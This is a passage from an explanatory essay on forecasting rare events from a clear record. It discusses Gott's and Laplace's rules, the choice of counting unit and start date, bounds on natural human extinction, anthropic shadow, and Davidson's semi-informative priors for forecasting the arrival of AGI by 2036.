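|---|---|---|
| Past exposure | 200,000 years | 117 billion births |
| 95% range for the time left | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 23 to 35,100 years |
| Chance of ending within 100 years | 0.05% | 10% |
| Chance of ending within 1,000 years | 0.5% | 53% |
| Chance of ending within 10,000 years | 4.8% | 92% |

Counting births instead of years raises the estimated probability of extinction in the next century by a factor of 200. Births have averaged about 585,000 a year over the 200,000 years of human history, and the present rate is 222 times that. If the birth count is taken as a claim about hazard, the yearly danger of extinction is now 222 times its historical average. Someone worried about weapons and laboratories might accept something like that, but it is hard to see why more births would make an asteroid strike more likely.

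Another weakness of the birth clock is that its range in years depends on assumptions about future population size and lifespan. Bostrom calculates that if the population levels off at 12 billion and people live for about 80 years, there is a 75% chance that the species ends within 1,200 years. If the population shrinks drastically or people live far longer, the same number of births could take millions of years.

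Gott's own article uses both years and births. It estimates from years that humanity will last another 5,100 to 7.8 million years. It then uses births to put the chance that humans will colonise the galaxy at one in a billion, on the ground that anyone alive today would then be among the first billionth of all humans born. At the present birth rate, 7.8 million years would add roughly a quadrillion births. The chance that humanity lasts that long is one in 40 if we count years and about one in 8,700 if we count births.

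Gott offers some outside evidence for the calendar version. The average mammal species lasts about two million years, *Homo erectus* lasted 1.6 million and the Neanderthals 0.3 million, all within the total lifetime of 0.2 to 8 million years that the calendar range implies. Counting by births instead gives a total under 236,000 years, shorter than any of these. Fossils are good evidence about the dangers other species faced, but not about those that humans have invented.

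### The prior inside the Copernican method

Caves returned to the subject in 2008 to show that Gott's method relies on a prior, although it seems to assume only that the observer arrives at no special moment. Caves imagines a very large collection of things of one kind, with starting dates scattered evenly through time and lifetimes following any pattern. If a forecaster picks one that is in progress without learning its age, Gott's rule holds whatever the pattern of lifetimes, because half of all such things are in the first half of their lives. But the rule is useless in this case, because a forecaster who does not know the age cannot turn a ratio into a date.

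Now find out the age, T. The only things that still matter are those that have reached the same age, and the share of them that last another t years depends entirely on the pattern of lifetimes. If Π(x) is the chance that a thing of this kind lasts at least x years, the chance that it lasts to T + t, given that it has reached T, is

Π(T + t)/Π(T)

This equals Gott's T/(T + t) only if Π(x) is proportional to 1/x, which means that the weight on each possible lifetime L falls off as 1/L². The usual derivation reaches this weight from a prior of 1/L. Caves objects that it omits a selection effect, because a thing that lasts twice as long is twice as likely to be in progress when an observer arrives. Allowing for this cancels the second factor of 1/L, so learning the age only rules out lifetimes shorter than T.

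Caves's formula has exactly the same form as E_now/E_then. A clock whose reading is always proportional to 1/Π gives the same forecasts as the prior Π, for any pattern of lifetimes. Choosing a clock is therefore equivalent to choosing a prior on lifetimes, so the argument about Gott's hidden prior is also an argument about which clock to use.

In December 1999 Caves challenged Gott's rule with a bet. He compiled a notarised list of 24 dogs belonging to members of a university physics department and offered Gott $1,000 on each of the six that were more than ten years old. Caves would win if the dog died before reaching twice its age. Gott's rule gives that an even chance, and Caves offered him two-to-one odds, so by his own rule Gott could expect a total profit of $3,000. Gott declined, saying that the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died.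 A forecaster who knows roughly how long dogs live should not use a prior that treats ten years and ten centuries alike.

A baseball example is closer to forecasting an event that hasn't happened yet. In 1996, when the Chicago White Sox had not won a World Series since 1917, Gott predicted with 95% confidence that they would win one between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005. Caves calculates that Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by then, whereas assuming that every major-league club has an equal chance each year puts it at 26%. One win is only weak evidence for the second estimate over the first. The better argument against Gott's rule is that players, owners and managers all turn over within a few decades, so a long losing run doesn't make a thousand more years of losing plausible.

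The philosophers Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend the core of Gott's idea against this attack. They point out that Gott meant the rule for cases where we have no other information about how long such things last, which excludes dogs. They imagine a visitor to a geyser park who knows nothing about geysers. Stopwatches show that one geyser has been shooting for a few minutes and another for years. They argue that the visitor should expect the second to go on for longer. The philosopher Elliott Sober had objected that without data we should collect some before making any prediction. Monton and Kierland answer that the visitor would be astonished to see a geyser stop after millions of years, but not after a few seconds. They admit that Sober's refusal to predict breaks no rule of logic.

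Monton and Kierland also dispute Caves's cancellation. They argue that the forecaster's prior may already describe things that exist now, in which case it already includes the allowance for long-lived things, and adding the allowance again would count it twice. Caves also assumes that starting dates are evenly scattered, which evidence might contradict. If everything of the kind in question existed at present, for example, no allowance would be needed. This is a fair answer to the charge that Gott's derivation is a blunder, but the method still depends on its prior. Monton and Kierland say that the prior determines whether a forecaster can learn anything about the future from age. They note that for people past infancy, greater age means less time left.

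Bostrom raises two related objections, citing Caves and *Lifetime prediction from only present age: fact or fiction?*, a 2001 paper by the statisticians Ledford, Marriott and Crowder. The first is that a forecaster must use whatever else is known. For example, a member of a gang that plans to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not use the monument's age to predict how long it will survive. The second is that an observer who could have arrived before a thing began, or after it ended, learns from finding it in progress that it probably lasts a long time. Gott could restrict the method to cases of real ignorance, but Bostrom replies that this would exclude humanity's future, since people know a good deal about what might end the species.

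The same objections apply to counting births. Bostrom prefers the philosopher John Leslie's version of the argument, which starts from an explicit prior. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance that there will be 200 billion humans in total and a 95% chance that there will be 200 trillion. If that person reasons as a random human, being roughly the 60 billionth is a thousand times as likely in the smaller population, which raises the 5% to 98%. But if a population a thousand times larger is also a thousand times more likely to contain that person, the two factors cancel, as they did for Caves, and the probability returns to 5%. Philosophers still disagree about whether to include the second factor.

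### Ignorance of scale on one clock only

Monton and Kierland think the best defence of Gott's prior, for someone who knows nothing about how long a thing lasts, comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes. Jaynes required that the forecast should not depend on the date of the visit or, as with the scale-invariant prior on rates, on the unit of time. If the duration L can be any positive number, only a prior proportional to 1/L meets both requirements. Monton and Kierland call this a beautiful result that rarely applies in practice, because forecasters nearly always know some scale, such as that no geyser on Earth will outlast the Sun.

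Jaynes's requirement covers only unit conversions that multiply every length by the same number, such as minutes to years. These are exactly the conversions that leave E_now/E_then unchanged. Converting from years to births, or from years to uses of a machine, stretches some periods more than others, and no prior can be scale-free in both units.

For the machines, counting uses and counting years can give very different estimates. A forecaster who counts uses and claims to have no idea of scale takes the chance of reaching a given total without a fire to be proportional to one over that total. Because the total quadruples every year, that chance falls to a quarter of its value each year, which gives the fire-free period a half-life of six months. The forecaster therefore has a definite opinion about calendar time, despite claiming to have no idea of scale. A forecaster who counts years and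 claims the same ignorance assigns the fire-free period no fixed half-life in calendar time, but does have strong views about uses, considering a fire at the billionth use far less likely than one at the thousandth.

Claiming ignorance, then, does not determine which unit to count trials in. *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future* (2022) accepts one of Gott's conclusions as plausible and equivalent to Laplace's rule, but proposes a separate standard, which it calls objective, for deciding whether to count time, population or some other measure.

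## How much depends on the date from which counting starts?

A forecaster who has settled on a clock still has to decide when the record begins. In the time-invariant rule, t/(T + t), the record length T appears only in the denominator, so a later start date always raises the estimate. Cutting the record in half multiplies the estimate by

2(T + t)/(T + 2t)

which is close to 2 when the horizon t is short compared with T. After 80 clear years the chance of the event in the next year is 1/81, or 1.2%, and after 40 it is 1/41, or 2.4%. Over the next 80 years the same halving matters less, raising the estimate from 50% to 67%. A very recent start pushes the estimate towards certainty. Someone who started counting a week ago would give a 98% chance of the event within a year.

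### Four kinds of start date

Suppose a museum put a painting on display in December 1926, and nobody has stolen it. Burglars tried and failed in 1986. In 2006 the museum moved the painting to a new building with modern alarms. In 2024 a theft elsewhere led newspapers to ask whether this painting was safe. A forecaster now wants to estimate the chance that someone will steal it in the next five years.

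| Counting starts when | Clear years | Chance of theft in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Theft became possible (1926) | 100 | 4.8% |
| Someone first tried (1986) | 40 | 11% |
| Conditions last changed (2006) | 20 | 20% |
| People began to worry (2024) | 2 | 71% |

Counting from 1926 leaves out only years in which nobody could have stolen the painting from the museum. Those years would have passed without a theft whatever the later risk, so leaving them out loses no evidence. The forecaster still assumes that a theft was as likely in 1930 as in 2020.

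Counting from the first attempt assumes that the event hardly ever happens unless someone tries to bring it about, which suits inventions. The research organisation Epoch AI explains the common choice of 1956 for AGI this way, since people had not seriously tried to build it before then. Davidson gives the general condition that failure before the start date should provide very little evidence about the chance of success after it. The painting doesn't meet that condition, because thieves could have tried at any time in the sixty years before 1986 and apparently didn't, which is evidence about how often thieves try.

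Starting the count when conditions last changed assumes that the old hazard is no guide to the new one. The new alarms presumably made theft harder, yet restarting the count in 2006 raises the estimate from 4.8% to 20%, because the rule assumes no prior knowledge of the new building. If conditions have improved, the old record is still useful, because today's hazard should be no higher than the old one.

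Someone who starts counting when people began to worry assumes that the danger began with the news coverage. If the worry followed a real change, such as the arrival of a new gang, the date of that change is a better start date. If only the coverage changed, the earlier years are as informative as the later ones.

Sometimes the start date is when measurements began. Flood maps for the Ahr valley in Germany relied on river flows measured since 1947 and used a reference flow of 241 cubic metres a second. They left out the floods of 1804 and 1910, which reached an estimated 1,100 and 500 cubic metres a second respectively. The flood that devastated the valley in July 2021 was perhaps as large as the one in 1910, but the measurements used for the maps included no flood of that size.

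### Dropping years changes the prior

The table for the painting varies so much partly because the time-invariant rule has almost no opinion of its own about how rare thefts are. Davidson's method lets the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, 1/N, which is the chance of the event on the very first trial. With one virtual success and n clear trials, the chance of the event in the next k trials is

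k/(N − 1 + n + k)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. The formula depends only on the sum of N and n, so moving the start date to leave out fifty years without the event gives the same estimate as choosing a prior with N lower by fifty.

If the forecaster already thought thefts of this kind were rare and set N at 300, the four start dates would give estimates between 1.2% and 1.6%, compared with 4.8% to 71% under the time-invariant rule. Davidson illustrates the reason with a traveller who has had ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. Someone who started by giving rain an even chance each day now puts it at 1 in 12, while someone who started at 1 in 50 has moved only to 1 in 60. When the record barely changes the estimate, leaving out part of it can't make much difference. The forecast then depends on N, which the forecaster has to justify by other means.

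As a compromise, a forecaster who thinks each of the eighty years before the new building should count half as much as a year in it can start counting in 2006 and add forty to Laplace's N. The chance of theft in five years is then 5/66, or 7.6%.

### Records that begin with an occurrence

Many forecasters start counting from the last time the event happened, because that is the date they know. Sevilla and Erdil warn against also treating that occurrence as evidence of how often such events happen. In their example, a forecaster in September 2022 wants the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in Chile before 2030, seven and a half years ahead, and knows only that the last one struck in September 2015. Counting that quake as an occurrence, in addition to Laplace's virtual success, gives 1 − (7/14.5)², or 77%. But the quake was bound to be in the record, as the 1945 bombings were in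 the nuclear count, because the count starts from it. Leaving it out gives 1 − 7/14.5, or 51.7%.

The intervals between several quakes show why the opening one drops out. The quakes of 2010, 2014 and 2015 left gaps of about four years and one year, followed by seven quiet years. At a rate of λ quakes a year, the probability of that pattern is proportional to

λe^(−4λ) × λe^(−λ) × e^(−7λ) = λ²e^(−12λ)

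Three quakes complete two gaps, so λ is squared in the likelihood. With the scale-invariant prior, the chance of another 7.5 quiet years is (12/19.5)². The table shows this calculation alongside those for the last quake alone and for all fourteen quakes since 1906.

| Record starts with the quake of | Length in years | Chance of a quake, opening quake left out | Opening quake counted |
|---|---|---|---|
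| 2015 | 7 | 51.7% | 77% |
| 2010 | 12 | 62.2% | 77% |
| 1906 | 116.5 | 55.6% | 58% |

The two figures of 77% agree by coincidence. The mistake matters most when the record contains few quakes. The start date matters much less here than it did for the painting, because a record with several quakes gives direct evidence of the rate.

Sevilla and Erdil's calculations for three and fourteen quakes leave out the virtual success, but the table of recommendations in the same article adds it to every record. Adding it has the same effect as counting one more quake, so a forecaster who follows the recommendations would get 77% and 58% from those records. Sevilla and Erdil recommend it because otherwise a record with one occurrence would give the same estimate as a record with none.

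### Choosing the start date after seeing the record

Leaving out the opening quake doesn't correct for the choice of 2010 as the start. That year looks like a natural beginning because three quakes came close together starting then, so a forecaster who starts there has selected a busy period. Even without the opening quake, the two that followed give a rate of one every six years, compared with one every nine years since 1906.

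When the event has never happened, a forecaster can choose a start date to get a particular answer. Counting from t(1 − q)/q years ago gives an estimate of q over t years. For the painting, starting five years ago gives a five-year estimate of 50%, and starting 45 years ago gives 10%. No start before 1926 makes sense, so the estimate can't fall below 4.8%, which leaves less freedom than with clocks. There is still enough for someone who begins with a conclusion to find a respectable date that supports it.

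Forecasters can also make a mistake unintentionally by starting the count when people began discussing the event. This breaks Gott's assumption that the forecast is made at an ordinary moment. Gott told readers of *New Scientist* that they could apply his formula to their employer or their country on the day the magazine came, because its arrival had nothing to do with the history of either. A forecast prompted by a headline, with a record that starts at the headline, is more like a prediction made at a wedding of how long the marriage will last.

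Suppose an analyst reviews a hundred new worries, each exactly one month after it first made the news. The rule gives each worry an even chance of coming true in the next month, because that period is as long as the one already counted, so the analyst should expect about fifty disasters. Far fewer worries in the news come true that quickly. Restarting the count after each near miss inflates estimates just as badly. The morning after the failed burglary of 1986, a forecaster using this method would have put the chance of a successful theft within five years above 99.9%. The burglary was a reason to raise the estimate, but not to discard sixty years of evidence.

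### When the start date stops mattering

If exposure grows fast enough, the early part of the record has little effect on the estimate. Suppose the cumulative total doubles every year, as it might for uses of a popular new machine. Ten years ago the total was 1/2¹⁰ of what it is now, so only about 0.1% of past exposure came before the last ten years. The table gives the chance of the event in the next year for several start dates, assuming the record began long ago and the doubling continues.

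| Counting starts | Counted in years | Counted in uses, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years ago | 1.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 years ago | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 3 years ago | 25% | 53% |
| 1 year ago | 50% | 67% |
| 1 month ago | 92% | 95% |

A forecaster who counts uses can ignore disputes about what happened more than a few years ago, though a very recent start date still pushes the estimate towards certainty. If the forecaster instead counts doublings of the total number of uses, the estimates return to those in the first column, and the choice of start date matters again.

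The start date also stops mattering when the forecaster already knows the hazard. Caves describes an atom that was excited 15 minutes ago and decays at a known constant rate, with an average life of 20 minutes. Its chance of lasting another hour is e^(−3), or 5%, however long ago it was excited. Gott's rule gives 20%, because it treats the atom's age as evidence about a rate that is already known.

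Calendar time gives ancient years the same weight as recent ones. If the count for AGI starts in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate work since society began, it gains nearly 7,000 years without AGI. Technology barely changed in most of those years. Davidson corrects for this by weighting each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, scaled so that an average year since 1956 counts as one trial. The years before 1956 then amount to between 139 and 220 trials, depending on the measure.

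### How long has humanity avoided natural extinction?

Ancient years deserve full weight when the danger has nothing to do with human activity. Asteroids and volcanoes threatened people 100,000 years ago much as they do now. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to put an upper limit on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes.

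They assume a constant rate μ, so the chance of surviving T years is e^(−μT), and ask which rates would make the actual record very surprising. A rate of 2.3/T makes the record ten times less likely than a rate near zero does, because e^(−2.3) is about 1/10. A rate of 13.8/T makes it a million times less likely. They are modestly confident that the true rate is below the first figure and nearly certain that it is below the second. Both bounds are inversely proportional to T, so choosing a start date that doubles T halves them.

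| Start of the human record | Years | Yearly risk probably below | Yearly risk almost certainly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Fossil in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

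These statements describe how well each rate fits the record, and a forecaster needs a prior to turn them into probabilities. With the flat prior behind the time-invariant rule, there is exactly a 10% chance that the true rate exceeds the figure in the third column. Under the same prior, the chance of extinction in the next century is 0.05% based on a record of 200,000 years and 0.005% based on the *Homo* record.

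The longest record, two million years for *Homo*, depends on the most debatable assumption. Several species of *Homo* died out in that time, including *Homo habilis*, which lasted about 700,000 years. Only the line of descent that led to living people has an unbroken record, so the bound applies to the risk that the whole line ends, which may be lower than the risk to one species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare their bounds with the fossil record of other mammals. The highest extinction rate they cite, 1.8 per million species-years, is about 1 in 560,000 a year. This is well below the *Homo sapiens* bounds but above the *Homo* bound of 1 in 870,000. Other mammal estimates, of 0.4 and below, are lower than all of these bounds.

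The bounds apply directly only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined, which excludes nuclear weapons and man-made climate change. But they can help test claims about natural dangers that modern life may have made worse. For natural disease to carry a yearly extinction risk above 1 in 1,000 today, modern travel and crowding must have multiplied the old risk at least 14 times under the most cautious bound, and at least 870 times under the tightest.

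### Evidence that only survivors can see

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that people who estimate the risk of extinction-level catastrophes from their observed frequency will systematically underestimate it, since any catastrophe that prevented observers from existing is missing from the record. If a species needs a long time to develop science, anyone able to date fossils will find a long history behind them, however dangerous the world is.

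Snyder-Beattie and colleagues test how far this could weaken their bounds. They assume that a species must pass some further step, such as developing language or writing, before it can study its own past, and they recalculate the bounds given that humans passed it. If the step happens by chance at a constant rate, the probable limit on the *Homo sapiens* record rises from 1 in 87,000 to at most about 1 in 53,000. The correction is small because, at a high extinction rate, only species that became observers unusually fast would survive to study their past. If the typical survival time were 1,000 years, those species would look back on about 1,000 years, far less than the 200,000 years that humans look back on.

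The bound can become much weaker if observers need a fixed time τ to appear. The likelihood is then e^(−μ(T − τ)), which is the ordinary formula with the start date set τ later. If observers took exactly 190,000 years to appear, only the last 10,000 years would count as evidence, and the probable limit would weaken to about 1 in 4,300 a year. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is about 1 in 500 million (they print 1 in 200 million), and anyone who accepts that much luck can hardly rule out that observers might have appeared early. They also note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, so the timing was not fixed.

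The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed even with a fixed time. The adjusted calculation takes it as given that humans survived long enough to become observers, and then asks what the rest of the record adds. But surviving that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. The full evidence is that the species has lasted 200,000 years and that observers appeared within that time. Its probability is

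(chance that observers appear within 200,000 years, given survival) × e^(−200,000μ)

The first factor is the same for every μ, so it drops out when the forecaster compares rates, and the original bounds return unchanged.

Thomas considers a researcher studying ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives are strong evidence about the diet if the researcher picked the ten at random when they were young, but almost no evidence if the researcher went looking for centenarians. To show that humanity's record can be informative in the same way, Thomas imagines a Martian whose existence never depended on what happened on Earth. The Martian could read the Earth's record without survivor bias and would conclude that the extinction rate is low. A human with the same record knows only one more thing, that they are the human and not the Martian, and Thomas sees no reason for that to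 change the estimate.

Thomas acknowledges that the weak point is how to reason from one's own existence. The argument applies ordinary chances directly, without first imagining an observer who doesn't yet know who they are, and people who start by imagining one can reach different answers. The same dispute divides philosophers over Leslie's argument from birth rank. It matters little for the extinction bounds unless observers need a nearly fixed time to appear. The chance-step correction that Thomas rejects weakens the bounds by less than a factor of two, while moving the start from the first *Homo sapiens* to the first *Homo* tightens them by a factor of ten.

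## How far did these choices move a forecast of artificial general intelligence?

In 2021 Davidson applied all of these choices to the arrival of AGI and recorded how far each one moved the forecast. The funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, wanted the forecast to inform its work on the risks of advanced AI. Davidson asked what someone could reasonably believe about AGI's arrival after going into isolation in 1956, the year a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a research field. Once a year, this person learns only how many people work on AI, how much computing power they use and whether AGI exists yet. The forecast runs to the end of 2036 because Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, had said in 2016 that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years.

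### Why Laplace's rule gives 20%

By the end of 2020, researchers had worked on AI for 64 years without producing AGI. With calendar years as trials, Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI in 2021 at 1/66. For the 16 years to the end of 2036 it gives

16/(64 + 16 + 1) = 16/81 = 20%

Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule, applied at Dartmouth in 1956, would have given a 50% chance of AGI within one year and 91% within ten. Replacing Laplace's one virtual success with half of one lowers the ten-year figure only to 82%. Anyone in 1956 could have known that ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year. Under Laplace's rule, though, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it has not arrived so far, so the estimate starts much too high and is still too high after 64 years without success.

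### Four inputs in place of one rule

Laplace's rule settles four things without asking the forecaster, and Davidson turns each of them into an input. Two are the start date and the definition of a trial. The third is the first-trial probability, 1/N, which expresses how hard the task looked before anyone had tried it. The last is the number of virtual successes, v, which controls how quickly the estimate falls as failures accumulate. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is

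1/(N + n/v)

If a forecaster starts with a yearly chance of 1/100 and then sees 50 years of failure, the estimate drops to 1/150 with one virtual success, 1/600 with a tenth of one, and 1/105 with ten. Davidson considers the drop to 1/600 far too large, since 50 failures are not very surprising when the yearly chance is 1/100. The drop to 1/105 seems too small. Davidson prefers between a half and one virtual success, and mostly uses one.

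With one virtual success, the chance that the next k trials all fail is a product in which nearly everything cancels:

(N+n−1)/(N+n) × (N+n)/(N+n+1) × … × (N+n+k−2)/(N+n+k−1) = (N+n−1)/(N+n+k−1)

What remains is the chance of at least one success, the formula used earlier for the museum painting:

k/(N + n + k − 1)

For AGI as seen from the end of 2020, n is 64 and k is 16. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a forecast of 16/379, or 4.2%, and a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives 16/179, or 8.9%. Laplace's rule, which sets N to 2, again gives 16/81, or 19.8%.

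If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then before any trials have been observed, the formula gives an even chance of at least one success in the first N − 1 trials. Choosing 1/300 therefore amounts to giving AGI, in 1956, an even chance of arriving within 299 years.

### Where 1/300 came from

No data set lists the first-year success rates of projects like AGI, so Davidson looked at four groups of roughly comparable cases.

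| Comparison | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter reading |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 |

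For the first group, Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so a cautious reading assumes only a 25% chance of success within a century, which gives a first-trial probability of 1/300. The second group is a check on the method. If scientists are pursuing ten transformative technologies and each is given a high chance, the method will predict several revolutions a decade, which is too many to expect. The conjectures have the best data but are the least relevant to AGI.

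Davidson settled on a first-trial probability between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 in the middle, and called all the arguments for this range fairly weak. Others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. Across Davidson's range, the forecast for 2036 runs from 1.5% to 8.9%, before any change of unit or start date. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, stresses that the result depends heavily on which comparisons the forecaster picks. It also misprints the best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the forecast for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4%, or 1/25, would give a 2036 forecast of 16/104, or 15%.

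If the forecaster allows that AGI may be impossible, raising the first-trial probability can lower the forecast. Davidson gave impossibility a 20% weight at the start and updated it on the 64 failures. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the weight rises to 23%. With 1/10, it rises to 67%, because 64 failures in a row would be surprising if AGI were possible and that easy. The forecast for 2036 is then 5.9%, lower than the 7.9% from a first-trial probability of 1/50. Davidson considered this a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

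### Moving the start date

The table shows the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 for five start dates. The last four rows are from Davidson, and the row for Laplace's rule uses the same formula.

| First-trial probability | 5000 BC | 1650 | 1945 | 1956 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 0.23% | 4.1% | 17% | 20% | 43% |
| 1/50 | 0.23% | 3.7% | 11% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 0.22% | 3.3% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 12% |
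| 1/300 | 0.22% | 2.3% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.20% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

There is a reason for each start date. Around 2000, a billion dollars was first enough to buy machines about as powerful as a human brain, by one estimate of the brain's computing power. The first digital computer dates from 1945, and philosophers began trying to express reasoning in symbols around 1650. Starting in 5000 BC treats every attempt to automate work as an attempt at AGI.

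Under Laplace's rule, the choice among these dates changes the forecast almost two-hundredfold. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the three modern dates all give between 4% and 5%. The denominator already includes 299 before any failures are counted, so adding or removing a few decades hardly changes it.

The exception is the column for 5000 BC, where 7,000 failures outweigh any first-trial probability and the forecast is about 0.2% in every row. Davidson corrects for this by weighting early years by population, economic growth or technical progress, which reduces those failures to between 139 and 220. Davidson measures technical progress by growth in French income per person, because France has long records and was near the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast becomes 2.7% to 3.1%, depending on the measure, compared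 with 4.2% when counting starts in 1956. Even the forecast from Laplace's rule falls to between 5% and 7%.

The repair brings the forecast back into a sensible range by letting a year count for more or less than one trial. The forecaster then has to define a trial by something other than a calendar year.

### Counting research instead of years

Davidson's first alternative to the calendar year is a 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years that people have ever spent on AI. The argument for counting in percentages starts from a model of technological progress that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers. Then

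dA/dt = δ · L · A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ says how past progress affects the productivity of research. If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make later ones easier. If it is negative, the easy ideas go first and the rest are harder to find.

Two assumptions lead from this model to the unit. The first is that φ is less than 1. If φ were exactly 1, the growth rate of technology would rise in step with the number of researchers, yet through the twentieth century researcher numbers grew exponentially while technology advanced at a roughly steady rate. With φ below 1, adding up the equation over time gives

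A = constant × R^(1/(1−φ))

where R is the total of researcher-years so far. If φ is one half, A grows as the square of R, so 1% more research raises the level of technology by 2.01%, whether R is a thousand or a million. The second assumption is that each 1% rise in the level of technology carries the same unknown chance of producing AGI. Together they make every 1% increase in total research an equal trial.

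An alternative is to count each researcher-year as a trial. Davidson objects that this concentrates the forecast in too short a period. With one virtual success, the middle half of the probability falls between a third of the median amount of research and three times the median, whatever N is. Research that grows by 11% a year crosses that ninefold range in 21 years. On the percentage count, with a first-trial probability equivalent to 1/300 a year, the middle half runs from about 40 to about 360 years of effort, if such growth could last that long.

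The percentage count also gives odd results if the number of researchers levels off, because each further 1% takes longer and longer to add. Davidson calculates that if the number grew by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stayed constant, there would still be a 41% chance of no AGI after 1.2 million years. The count also ignores what a rush of people into a field may suggest about how well the field is going.

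### From 4% to 8%

A new unit needs a new first-trial probability. Davidson derives it from the old one by estimating the research growth that the calendar forecast assumed, and settles on 4.3% a year, the average growth of the American research workforce from 1930 to 2014. If AI research had grown at that rate, the two units should give the same forecast, but it grew faster. Estimates range from 3% to 21% a year, and the preferred figure of about 11% comes from counts of peer-reviewed papers.

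At 11%, each calendar year holds about two and a half years' worth of typical growth. The 64 years to 2020 become 159 trials, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40. The same formula gives

40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1) = 40/498 = 8.0%

which is nearly double the calendar figure. Had Davidson taken 8.6% as the typical growth of a research field, the answer would have been 5.1%.

### Counting computing power

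The third clock uses compute, the number of calculations used to develop an AI system. Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase over the largest amount anyone has used on one system. This follows the model above, with compute in place of researchers, and assumes that bigger training runs drive progress.

To connect the new unit to the old ones, Davidson had to convert between research and compute. OpenAI had found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, while total AI research doubled about once. Davidson therefore counts one doubling of research as five doublings of compute, so a tenfold rise in compute counts as much as about 11 calendar years of research at the typical pace.

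The count of trials starts from one dollar's worth of compute in 1956. By 2020 the price of a calculation had fallen by a factor of 100 billion, and the largest known training run, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. Compute had therefore increased tenfold nearly 18 times, which amounts to 193 trials. For 2036, Davidson assumed a further hundredfold fall in price and two levels of spending on the largest run. Spending $100 million would add 37 trials and give a forecast of 37/529, or 7%. Spending $100 billion would add 69 trials and give about 12%.

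Three further calculations start from estimates of how much computation brains and evolution have used. Two use the estimates to set a first-trial probability. The third drops the formula and spreads most of the probability evenly over the tenfold increases in compute between two of the estimates. All three give higher forecasts, and one shows how much the start date can matter when trials are measured in compute. It assumes an even chance of AGI by the time a training run matches all the computation in animal nervous systems over the course of evolution, an estimated 10⁴¹ operations. That assumption is pessimistic about difficulty, but the calculation also assumes that no run smaller than 10²¹ operations, roughly what a human brain does in two weeks, could have succeeded, so counting starts there. Only two and a half tenfold increases beyond that point had failed to produce AGI, against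 the 20 needed for even odds. With $100 million of spending, the forecast is 13%, almost twice the 7% from the count that begins in 1956. Averaging the four methods and the two levels of spending, Davidson arrived at 15%.

### What moved the forecast most

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
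| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The columns differ mainly in the first-trial probability and the assumed growth of research and compute. Davidson weighted the results from the three trial units together and got a central estimate of 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%.

These differences are large, but smaller than those that come from leaving the first-trial probability at Laplace's 1/2. Davidson first used that value and changed one input at a time. Moving the start date from 1800 to 2000 raised the forecast from 7% to 43%. Changing the trial definition gave forecasts from 14% to 71%, with the highest for trials of one researcher-year. The formula for absolute units gives 71% when total research is expected to grow to about three and a half times its current level by the end of the period.

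A low first-trial probability shrinks the first of these ranges drastically. At 1/300, starting in 1800 gives 3.0% and starting in 2000 gives 4.8%.

The start date affects only the count of past failures, but the unit also changes the number of trials still to come. In Davidson's tables, if AI research grows by 21% a year, switching from calendar years to researcher-years raises the forecast from 12% to 17% at a first-trial probability of 1/50, and more than triples it, from 1.5% to 5.3%, at 1/1,000. Someone who thinks AGI is very hard can safely ignore whether the start date is 1945 or 1956, but the choice between counting years and counting research still matters.

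### Is there such a thing as a first trial?

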